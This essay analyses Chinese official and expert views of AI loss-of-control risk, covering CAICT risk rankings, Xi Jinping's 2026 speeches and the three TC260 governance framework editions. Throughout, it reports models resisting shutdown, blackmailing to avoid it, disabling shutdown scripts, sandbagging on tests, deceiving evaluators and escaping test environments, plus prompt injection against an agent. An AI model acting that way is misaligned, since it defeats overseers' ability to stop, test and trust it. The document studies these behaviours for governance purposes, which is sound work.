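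The ranking is easier to defend as a guide to what officials should do first. A regulator can make a company fix a chatbot that leaks data this month, but it cannot inspect an AGI that does not yet exist. CAICT rates the risk "medium-low" but still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance. This defence works only if there will be time to give the risk higher priority later. Standards and test methods can take years to build, so CAICT is in effect assuming that a clear warning will come early enough to develop them.

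CAICT gives no example of a high-priority risk, but it rated two coding models high-risk in its own tests, which suggests that cyberattacks are near the top. The tests from its latest programme that Jeffrey Ding highlights in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* also concern existing products, such as coding models, agents and AI smartphones. The November report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which Concordia AI finds surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed their importance. The ranking may therefore leave out some catastrophes that CAICT worries about.

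### Does the reasoning still hold?

Within about two months, CAICT published much of the evidence against its own ranking in a separate governance report for industry, released in January 2026. The report's four authors come from CAICT, the AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down 7 times in 100, and others in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in 84% of cases. They also list "technology out of control" (技术失控) among the systemic problems that fast-changing models may bring.

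Their views on prediction undermine the ranking even more. They say no theory can tell in advance which abilities will emerge in a large model, and training cannot set precise limits on them. They ask readers to admit how limited their understanding of AI safety is, because all current analysis assumes present technical approaches. They even think it hard to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons, a much more familiar danger. It is difficult to hold these views and also be confident that loss of control is unlikely soon, since the next model may have abilities that nobody predicted.

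CAICT puts self-awareness and loss of control together under AGI and rates the pair as unlikely. The staged shutdown and blackmail tests show a problem with this category, though they do not show that AGI is near. A program can sabotage its own shutdown script without being self-aware or particularly general. If CAICT split the category, resistance to shutdown would count as a risk that current systems already show, and would presumably rank higher. Only the full escape of an AGI could arguably stay at medium-low.

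The spread of AI agents in 2026 makes the split look more necessary. In March, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that OpenClaw, an agent people were already running, could misread what its user wanted, and that hidden instructions in web pages could make it leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the same agent, which warned that it could spread misinformation, as AI Safety in China reports. These are mostly ordinary security problems, but an agent that does something its user never meant is out of control in the everyday Chinese sense.

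In May, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety" stagnated. By September, China's AI regulator had also warned about loss of control. The warning shows that the regulator is paying attention to the risk but is little evidence of how likely it is, so CAICT could reasonably answer that its estimate for AGI still stands. CAICT's judgement that the technology is immature is harder to defend now than it was in November 2025, and the low ranking now depends heavily on how short a period "near-term" covers.

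Other Chinese schemes have a similar weakness. In 面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究 ("Risk analysis and response strategies for large language models"), Jia Kun, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2026) have AI and human experts break down real incidents. They then grade risks as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security. Others can check these grades because they rest on real cases, but the method has little evidence for grading a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Weng, the Party School student who warned of an AI "Chernobyl", instead designs for the worst case. But without some estimate of likelihood, a planner cannot decide which of many possible disasters to prepare for first.

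### Experts who want preparation now

In the same month as CAICT's ranking, an expert group at the World Internet Conference, which CAC organises, gave a more urgent warning. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the group, and about 40 experts contributed. The group warned that AI threatens strategic stability, international security "and even human survival", and its concerns included loss of control as systems approach superintelligence. It wanted emergency procedures ready in advance, including ways to suspend risky experiments and stop the deployment of a model. There is little sign that the senior officials at the conference shared this urgency. AI Safety in China notes that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

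Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the two model AI laws, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend specific high-risk technologies. He cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. His proposal makes sense even if that is unlikely, since a power the government never uses does little harm, and he asks for strict conditions to prevent abuse. But he would add this "safety valve" only after China has passed a comprehensive AI law, and he concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs such a law now.

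Some of the scientists who take the risk seriously are also building the technology. Two of them, Zhu Songchun and Gao Wen, do not seem to have concluded that China should stop. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, he spoke of loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body, in which he also discussed routes to AGI and China's advantages in reaching it. Gao, one of the engineers behind the 2021 paper, wrote in late 2023 that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". He published this in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, where officials were more likely to see it than in an engineering journal.

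Safety budgets give a rough idea of how urgent experts think the problem is. In joint statements, Chinese and foreign scientists have called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have supported minimums of between 10% and 20% of staff or funding. An Ant Group executive claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models already worked on ethics, but Concordia AI could not verify this. These figures cover safety in general, so the share for loss of control must be smaller. They are still large, given that CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks.

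### Loss of control and rivalry between states

Li Yan studies technology and cybersecurity and directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. In a 2025 interview summarised by AI Safety in China, she named two global dangers. The first is that people could lose control of advanced AI systems that teach themselves. She noted that the UN Secretary-General had compared this danger to pandemics. The second is that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and, without ways of managing a crisis, slide into a confrontation nobody can stop.

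The two dangers could easily make each other worse. A government whose networks are attacked by a runaway system may mistake it for a rival's weapon and retaliate, and rivalry encourages the rushed deployment that Zheng warned about. If so, loss of control is more urgent than CAICT's ranking implies, because a system much weaker than AGI could start a crisis between states that distrust each other. The likelihood of disaster would then depend partly on diplomacy, which is not among CAICT's three variables.

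It is less clear how much weight Li herself puts on runaway AI. The interview was about technological competition between China and the United States, and much of it criticises Washington for cognitive warfare and for treating China's rise as a "tech war". Her warning is evidence that the idea has reached the security establishment, but it is not an estimate of how likely runaway AI is. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a similar connection in a more conciliatory tone. She argues that who leads in AI matters less than whether the two countries can keep its risks from growing into a global crisis, and she wants them to be able to communicate about major AI incidents.

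Other security experts worry more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. Xiao Xi, who heads the school of international affairs at Jilin University, fears that terrorists could use models stripped of their safeguards to obtain dangerous biological materials. Han Honggui, a computer scientist writing in the Central Party School's newspaper, warns of fast, adaptive cyberattacks and recommends using more AI to defend against them. The clearest timeline also concerns misuse. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research reports that Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao met foreign scientists in London in April 2026 and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skills could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year.

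### The sceptics

Some sceptics, such as Dai and Zhao, reject the danger in principle. Others, such as Wang and Ma, doubt only that present systems will lead to AGI. Their doubt supports the view that AGI is a long way off only if nothing better replaces those systems.

Another objection is that worrying about loss of control draws attention away from present harms. Dong's criticism of "existential risk" as an American framing is of this kind, and CAICT makes a practical version of the argument in its January report. It says global attention has moved from broad risks to the problems that hold up the use of AI in industry. It points to Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and to France, which called its 2025 meeting an "action" summit. CAICT also says that biased algorithms, invented facts and users' emotional dependence on chatbots have grown worse as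 AI has spread. Regulators can count these harms and order companies to reduce them, which they cannot do with the escape of an AGI.

But there is little sign in China that fear of runaway AI is taking needed attention away from present harms, contrary to what the complaint assumes. If either is losing attention to the other, it is probably the long-term risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes Chinese authorities as still focused mainly on information security and on whether content follows state rules. It adds that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Asia Society expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks shared work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

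Some writers see China falling behind as the urgent danger. In an article that Arcesati and Creemers discuss in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony and that generative AI will divide the world into haves and have-nots. They also fear mass unemployment, leaks of government data and foreign manipulation of public opinion. An expert with these priorities could accept that AGI might escape control but would still see slowing down as the greater risk. This probably makes the disagreement with someone like Zeng harder to settle than a dispute about probabilities.

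### Polls and changes over time

The survey evidence is old and poor. In an early March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, so the sample did not represent the population. *The State of AI Safety in China* adds that the meaning of "loss of control" in the poll is unclear, and that the poll did not ask people to weigh the dangers against the benefits. Concordia AI, which also drew on earlier polls, thought the Chinese public seemed to believe that advanced AI could cause extinction, but also that people could control the risks and that the benefits were greater. It advised caution because none of the polls had a fully representative sample.

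The same report relies on articles, speeches and joint statements for expert opinion, instead of a survey of researchers. This favours people with strong views and a platform. Concordia AI itself calls the Chinese experts who agreed on "red lines" with foreign scientists in 2024 a small but influential group. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. Their signatures show that concern had spread beyond laboratories, but not what a typical Chinese engineer thinks.

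Chinese researchers published about six papers a month on frontier AI safety in the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the following half-year. Many of these papers were about misuse or attacks on models, so the counts measure interest in safety more than fear of losing control. When Arcesati and Creemers reviewed four Chinese texts on AI in April 2024, they found worries about political content, national security and American dominance, and neither reviewer mentioned runaway AI. By the end of 2025, CAICT had included loss of control in its risk ranking, and Li Yan, of a national security think tank, had raised it too. More institutions acknowledge the danger now than in early 2024, but this does not mean that more of their experts expect it soon.

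## When did China's leaders begin to speak of it, and what have they said?

China's top leaders first mentioned AGI and risk together in April 2023. Xi Jinping's first known use of 失控 (loss of control) about AI came more than three years later, in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. Regulators had raised the issue before him, in the national safety framework of September 2024, which described AI competing with people for control. The steps in between are hard to date because outsiders usually see only an official summary of what a leader said, and at least one summary lacked the most important phrase.

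### "Risk prevention" and oversight, 2023–2024

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Politburo concluded at its quarterly meeting on the economy that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and that officials should "take risk prevention into account". Jiang and Feng report in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned AGI. The Politburo did not name the risks, but unwelcome content is the most likely one. That same month, CAC drafted rules requiring developers to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before release, to keep out subversion, violence and pornography. The Chinese term for AGI also loosely covers products like ChatGPT, so the statement is poor evidence that anyone in the Politburo was thinking about a machine that could rival people.

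Three months later, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, was much more explicit. He told the Security Council that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements published by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in the United States, also quotes him asking that "risks beyond human control do not occur". His remarks are close to the narrow definition of loss of control because they concern whether people could still stop the system. But he was speaking to foreign governments about peace and security, and he mentioned autonomous killing by machines in the same passage, so he may have been thinking largely of weapons.

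In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. This gave ministries a task, whereas the Politburo had only asked for attention to the issue. The plenum did not specify what those systems would monitor. In November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Their agreement limits what people delegate to AI but does not address a system that takes control without being given it. Still, Xi endorsed human control over one specific decision, which is more concrete than anything in the plenum's resolution.

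### Brakes and early warnings, 2025

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He warned that "reckless competition" among countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable but neglected danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that Premier Li Qiang had stressed AI safety at Davos a year earlier, but that nobody at this level had previously called international AI competition a gray rhino. Chinese officials rarely use the term for specific risks, and when they used it about finance, government action tended to follow.

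By the rhino, though, Ding meant rivalry between states, not a machine. His warning resembles the argument of scholars such as Liu Yidong, who think that competition wears down every safeguard. It also suited China's case against American export controls, so it is hard to tell how much was worry and how much was diplomacy. Ding then compared safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, saying that a driver who cannot rely on them dares not accelerate. The comparison presents safety as something that allows a country to develop AI faster, and Ding did not suggest that development might need to stop.

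On 28 February, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Xi put AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drug safety, and called for "preemptive prevention" in all of them. The study materials for the Third Plenum had similarly grouped AI with natural disasters. Officials already use inspections, alerts and emergency plans to handle floods and food poisoning, and two months later Xi applied the same routine to AI.

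Xi Jinping spoke about AI's risks on 25 April 2025, at the first Politburo study session on AI since October 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring the technology, for early warning of risks, and for emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the Chinese government had not used that phrase about AI before, and that the proposed systems were among the most specific safety measures in any high-level document to date.

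The three systems would deal with a leak or a crashed service fairly well. They are less reassuring for loss of control in the strict sense, because an emergency team may arrive too late to do much. Early warning would therefore matter most, and Xi did not say what would count as a warning. Only one of the six paragraphs Xinhua gave to his remarks after the expert lecture was about risk. Most of the others were about chips, data, industry, talent and winning an advantage in AI.

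Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference that July and argued that humanity should always control AI, a year before Xi used very similar words at the same event. Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, found his main messages similar to those of his 2024 speech there and saw few updates in the official summary. But Li explored some of the topics in more depth than the summary shows, and the government never published his full remarks.

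### The phrase missing from the January 2026 summary

The next relevant study session, on 30 January 2026, was about "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, AI in robots and other machines, and sixth-generation mobile networks. In the official summary, published the next day and translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to find scientific and effective ways to regulate and to "guard against related risks". The summary does not mention loss of control.

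The full speech came out four months later in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal. Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) announced that it would appear on 1 June. The summary had only a short phrase about related risks. In the full text, Xi (2026) calls for the same three systems as in April 2025 (monitoring, early warning and emergency response). He also calls for officials to deal in advance with new kinds of risk, such as 技术失控 (technology out of control), ethical lapses and the abuse of data.

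Outsiders cannot tell whether Xinhua's editors shortened what Xi said in January or somebody added the words before *Qiushi* printed the speech. If the editors shortened it, the absence of 失控 from the April 2025 summary proves very little, because Xi may have used the word there too. Editing would also partly explain why a reader of official news between January and June would have concluded that Xi had never raised the subject.

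Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT, was the expert who lectured at the January session. Two months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control over AGI only "medium-low" priority, but its governance report that January listed 技术失控 among the problems that fast-changing models may bring. Xi used the same four characters in his speech. Yu's lecture is not public and the phrase is not rare, so this may be a coincidence, but the phrase could plausibly have passed from CAICT's list of risks into Xi's speech through the lecture.

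It is unclear what Xi meant by "technology out of control" in January. AI is only one of several topics in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), and he worries at more length about local governments that follow trends and waste money on projects. The phrase could refer to an engineered microbe or a fusion accident as easily as to an AI system.

Premier Li Qiang seems to have been next. At the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian in June 2026, he warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, and he also mentioned disruption to jobs, security threats and ethical lapses. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so the quoted words may not be exact. If the summary is right, Li said this in public about three weeks before Xi did.

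### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. It was his first time at the event, as the German broadcaster DW noted, and the government published every word, in Chinese and English. Near the start he listed four "questions of the era" (时代之问). The official English is flatter than the Chinese in places:

| Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
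|---|---|
| "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how are people to live with them? |
| "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" | When algorithms take part in decisions, how can we guarantee 安全 (safety and security)? |
| "How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?" | When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up? |
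| "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?" | When the gap keeps growing, how can everyone benefit? |

The first question is odd because Xi calls AI a "trusted tool for humanity" a few minutes later, and people do not usually ask how to live with a tool. Chinese philosophers disagree about whether AI is a tool or something to live with, and Xi's speechwriters probably did not intend to take a side. Still, the question treats thinking machines as something people will have to deal with. The third question, in Chinese, is about whether rules can keep pace with the technology.

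The main passage on risk is the second of four "observations", in which Xi asks countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, in the wording of the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). Inherent (内生) risks arise inside the technology, for example from a flaw in a model. Secondary, or derivative (衍生), risks follow from its wider effects on society. TC260's framework uses the same terms and classes loss of control as a derivative risk, so the phrase covers both flaws in a model and wider consequences such as loss of control.

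Xi then repeats the April 2025 call for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems, and adds laws and regulations. These are meant to prevent abuse and malicious use, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He ends the passage by complaining about countries that overstretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. He does not name the United States, but its export controls are the obvious target.

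The term 失控 (loss of control) appears only near the end. In the English version, Xi says that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese text is more tightly constructed: the faster AI develops, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more exactly they must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. Xi thus presents the danger as growing with progress, which makes it difficult to treat as a distant problem, although he gives no date or probability.

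Xi did not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself. He described no incident or scenario, set no limits for developers, and did not ask anyone to slow down. He wants AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse, which is similar to Ding's point about a car needing brakes. He also encouraged open source, which fits poorly with permanent human control because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, takes this encouragement as a sign that China is not ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns, partly because free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

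The official summary was again milder than the speech. In *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the demand for human control but left out the whole paragraph containing the sentence about loss of control. The ministry may only have been saving space, since it also cut the horse and the trusted tool. Many foreign readers found the sentence about loss of control the most interesting, but the ministry evidently did not think they needed to see it.

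### Did Xi mean a machine with the wrong goals?

MIRI's memo reports that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is more definite than what he said in the speech, though the speech is one of the promising signals MIRI was collecting. The memo also quotes his sentence about forestalling loss of control, but omits the middle, which covers the direction of AI and the right amount of regulation. This makes loss of control look like the sentence's only subject.

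Much in the text supports Rebecca Arcesati's more cautious reading in DigiChina's forum, that 失控 here means AI systems going wrong in operation. An agent that deletes a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction would be out of control in the ordinary Chinese sense, and every measure Xi lists would be a sensible response to it. The measures are also a stock formula. He had prescribed nearly the same ones in January for all future industries, including hydrogen, so they don't show that he was thinking of AI with goals of its own.

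Arcesati also points to evidence on the other side. She thinks Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks may show concern about safety flaws in the design of models, and that his choice of words could reflect a stronger worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably. Unpredictable behavior that results from how developers trained a system is at least close to an alignment problem.

Two other details of the wording support this reading. Xi lists human control separately from abuse and malicious use, so he probably has in mind something besides criminal misuse. This is only weak evidence, however, because official Chinese prose often pairs phrases that mean almost the same thing. The stronger evidence is that Xi specifies *human* control (人类控制) in this speech, whereas "controllable" (可控) leaves open who does the controlling. Human control does not fit control of content or of chip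 supplies well. It is reasonable to conclude that he was talking about people keeping control of AI systems. The speech does not show whether he expects them to lose it through malfunction, too much reliance on machines, or a system that resists correction.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses more on where the passage appears. Lu writes in the same forum that leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it as a formality, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place here and had also discussed it at more length at a national science conference a few days before. The earlier texts support this, since risk came fifth of six paragraphs in the April 2025 summary and fifth of five points in the January 2026 speech, but second of four in Shanghai. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Shanghai event was partly a meeting on AI governance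 and the January session was about industry.

Lu argues that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, as a distant problem while China's own models lagged. As those models approach the frontier, China has to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. This would explain the timing even if Xi's private beliefs have not changed, and Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The shift could also be sincere, since a government has more reason to worry about powerful models when its own companies are building them.

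Future policy may clarify the speech's meaning more than further study of its wording. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Both measures would be consistent with either reading. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech speeds up technical safety research or only increases the regulator's control over the industry. Research into why models deceive or resist correction would be the better sign of concern about alignment, because a government that feared only malfunctions and bad content would have little reason to fund it.

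### The minister of state security

Chen Yixin, who heads the civilian intelligence service, has written about AI at least twice, and his two essays describe different dangers. The first appeared in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2025, ten days before the Politburo's session on AI. It was a long survey of threats to national security, from espionage to Taiwanese independence, and AI was the only technology named in its paragraph on technological change. Chen called AI's development "explosive" and wrote that it could reshape civilisation, the balance of power and the way societies govern themselves. He also accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking others from catching up. He proposed better assessment and prevention of risks, so that technology stays "safe, reliable and controllable".

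Concordia AI took the slogan as a sign that Chen was concerned about loss of control. That reading seems too generous, since the slogan could just as well be about content or supply. Chen's claim that AI could change how societies are governed is better evidence of a worry about the technology itself, whoever owns it. But that worry is about AI's effects on the state and the world order, and a perfectly obedient AI could cause most of them.

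In September 2026 Chen gave a more specific warning. According to Reuters, he said in a government outlet that the most advanced systems from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the networks that China depends on most, and he called for stronger AI security across the board. He seems to fear an attack, which safety researchers would call misuse rather than loss of control. If a foreign agency used Mythos to break into a Chinese power grid, the model would be doing what its operators wanted.

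The two dangers were harder to tell apart in 2026 than they would have been a year earlier. Reuters mentions in the same article that OpenAI's agents had escaped in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An American model could therefore reach a Chinese network without anyone in America having ordered it to, and the Chinese side might not know for days whether anyone had. Chen may have had this in mind, but Reuters does not report that he made the argument. Nor does it report that he mentioned Chinese models, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the restrictions of a British government test environment the month before. He would have had good reason to mention that case if his main worry was AI escaping its developers' control.

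The two worries lead to different policies. Fear of American models is a reason to strengthen networks, replace foreign software and build equally capable Chinese systems for defence. China could do all of this while developing AI as fast as possible. Fear of AI itself would apply to Moonshot and DeepSeek as much as to Anthropic, and would be a reason to restrain them. Chen's 2026 essay, as Reuters describes it, supports the defensive policies but gives little support to restraint. It is also hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint in July about countries that stretch national security too far in AI, since American officials could defend their restrictions on Chinese models in almost the same terms as Chen's.

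## What do the three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework say?

The AI Safety Governance Framework describes what losing control of AI would look like, which China's leaders do not do in their published remarks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has released an edition every September since 2024, under the guidance of CAC, the lead regulator. All three editions contain principles, a list of risks, countermeasures and guidelines, so a reader can compare a passage across years.

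The first edition mentions loss of control in one sentence about the future. By the third edition, TC260 was describing models that had refused to shut down or deceived their testers. None of the editions is binding, and the passages about loss of control are a small part of a long document that also covers illegal content, personal data and chip supplies.

| | 1.0 (9 September 2024) | 2.0 (15 September 2025) | 3.0 (14 September 2026) |
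|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Inherent, application and derivative | The same three |
| Place of loss of control | Last of the "ethical risks", under application | Derivative | Derivative, with related behaviour under the other two |
| Scenario | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | AI improves itself beyond what people can foresee; models deceive testers, hide abilities and refuse instructions |
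| Countermeasures | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, "one-click control" | Include controls for each stage of an agent's life |
| Principle | None on loss of control | Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | The same, with agents named as a prominent risk |
| Basis for grading | Features, functions and scenarios | Intelligence, application and scale | The same three factors as 2.0 |

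### From a future threat to a present defect

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, under a heading that places it "in the future". In a single sentence, TC260 writes that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from people. It gives no example and does not explain how one step would lead to the next. An engineer could watch for a program that copies itself, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness, a difficulty Chinese philosophers also ran into.

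The risk of a machine trying to seize control also fits oddly among application risks. China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) describes that class as covering possible misuse or abuse of the technology, but a machine that tries to seize control is not being misused. TC260 may have put the risk there because it had only two classes and the other was no better.

The 2025 edition added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects. According to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), these include challenges to employment and ethics. Loss of control moved there too. (Readers who rely on summaries should be careful here. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* seems to credit the first edition with all three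 classes, but the text of that edition has only two.)

In 2025, TC260 also added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence as a cause of loss of control. Such a leap would give little or no warning, while CAICT's "medium-low" rating for loss of control, published two months later, makes sense only if a clear warning comes in time. The two bodies answer to different ministries and seem to have been working from different assumptions.

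The third edition replaces the leap with something closer to a mechanism. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists a year of technical advances, including planning over long tasks, longer memory and agents that work across several applications. It then says that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It adds that whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance", in a literal translation. This passage closely resembles the slide that Zheng Nanning showed in Shanghai in July 2025, although that does not prove the slide was its source.

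"Attention and vigilance" is weak language for a possibility this serious. Still, the framework treats AI self-improvement as already under way, and an observer can in principle measure it, which is hard to do with an unexpected leap.

The larger change is in the class of inherent risks, meaning flaws in the technology itself. Under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations", TC260 describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypass security measures. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do, or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry draws on industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems.

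TC260's 2026 entry on deviating behaviour treats acquiring outside resources as a defect of models, whereas the 2024 sentence listed it among the things AI might do in the future, as a concern for ethicists. The new entry does not mention self-awareness or the search for power, because a model that breaks rules to complete a task can behave this way without either. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and their co-authors wrote in 2021 as if the danger depended on a machine's consciousness, an assumption the entry does not need.

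How a risk is classified also affects who has to act. If loss of control is an effect on society, responsibility is shared and falls on no particular company, whereas the developer is the obvious party to fix a flaw that makes a model deceive its testers. But the classification does not show how seriously TC260 takes a risk. As in the 2024 edition, the inherent risks also include "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software, which is more a complaint about American policy than a flaw in any model.

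Among the application risks, TC260 describes an agent that oversteps its rules while pursuing a legitimate goal, forms the intention to attack a computer system, and carries out the attack by itself. In severe cases, this could cause a widespread security incident without warning. This scenario does not involve misuse either, because the agent attacks the system to complete an acceptable task its owner gave it.

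Only the most general version of the fear remains in the derivative class. TC260 explains the class by describing AI as a science that simulates and extends human intelligence, and so affects the structure of society, the environment, culture and ethics. It lists last the possibility that AI might escape human control. The Korean news site OhmyNews highlights some of the framework's broader concerns, including damage to cultural diversity, a widening gap in access to intelligence, and limits set by carbon targets. Derivative risks take up about two of the document's 48 Chinese pages, compared with six for application risks. The discussion of derivative risks has stayed short, and the framework has grown in the parts about models and agents that companies already run.

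Much of the relevant text does not use the phrase "loss of control", including the entry on models that deceive their evaluators. The framework also uses the phrase for other risks. In the first edition, it describes AI in finance or energy that fails because of improper use or an outside attack. In the second, TC260 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might get hold of it. In the third, a single warehouse robot can go out of control and disrupt the rest of the fleet.

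### What TC260 tells people to do about it

The first edition ends with a table that pairs every risk with its countermeasures. The only technical measure TC260 lists for AI becoming uncontrollable is efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety. This would help a hospital whose diagnostic system fails, but it does not cover the company training the model, where an attempt to seize control would presumably start.

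The governance measures paired with this risk are just as loosely connected to it. They include labelling AI services so that people can trace them, training more safety specialists and exchanging experience with other countries. The same document includes research into why models make the decisions they do, but the table assigns it to flaws in models and algorithms. Filing the risk under ethics therefore separates it from a more useful measure, because explaining a model's decisions is more useful against a machine with hidden aims than labelling its output.

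Other parts of the first edition are better. TC260 tells developers to develop reliable alignment algorithms so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. This edition classes loss of control as an ethical risk, so the instruction covers it, at least on paper. TC260 also says users in key sectors should make sure that AI works under human authorisation, avoid relying on it completely for decisions, and be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. The measures for users are a sensible response to passive loss of control.

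The second edition is more direct. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe its measures in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). In a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control, TC260 tells developers to build a control system into the critical stages of an AI system so that people make the final decisions. For "extreme situations", it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". A circuit breaker here cuts a system off when something crosses a set limit, and one-click control would presumably let an operator stop the system with a single command.

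Both are good ideas for a system that malfunctions, but they are less useful against one that interferes with the switch. A box in TC260's third edition gives examples of models that changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. TC260 writes that such behaviour poses new challenges to people's ability to operate and interrupt a model, and to the validity of safety tests. Making a switch "one-click" doesn't make it harder for a model to disable, so a breaker has to sit somewhere the model can't reach, for example in the power supply or in a separate program with its own permissions.

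The same box raises a problem for grading and testing. If a model deliberately performs worse when it detects a test, its developer may conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a China National Radio page on what the new edition focuses on, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting institutions, describes an assessment in three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine and spot-check them. The extra layers help against a company that cheats, but they add less against a model that deliberately underperforms, unless the later testers use methods the model does not recognise. Li also says that the content and setting of tests should keep changing, which may be more important for this reason.

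Another official, Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre, told the same reporters that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work. Only the guardrail testing bears much on loss of control, and he did not mention models that hide their abilities.

### The principle

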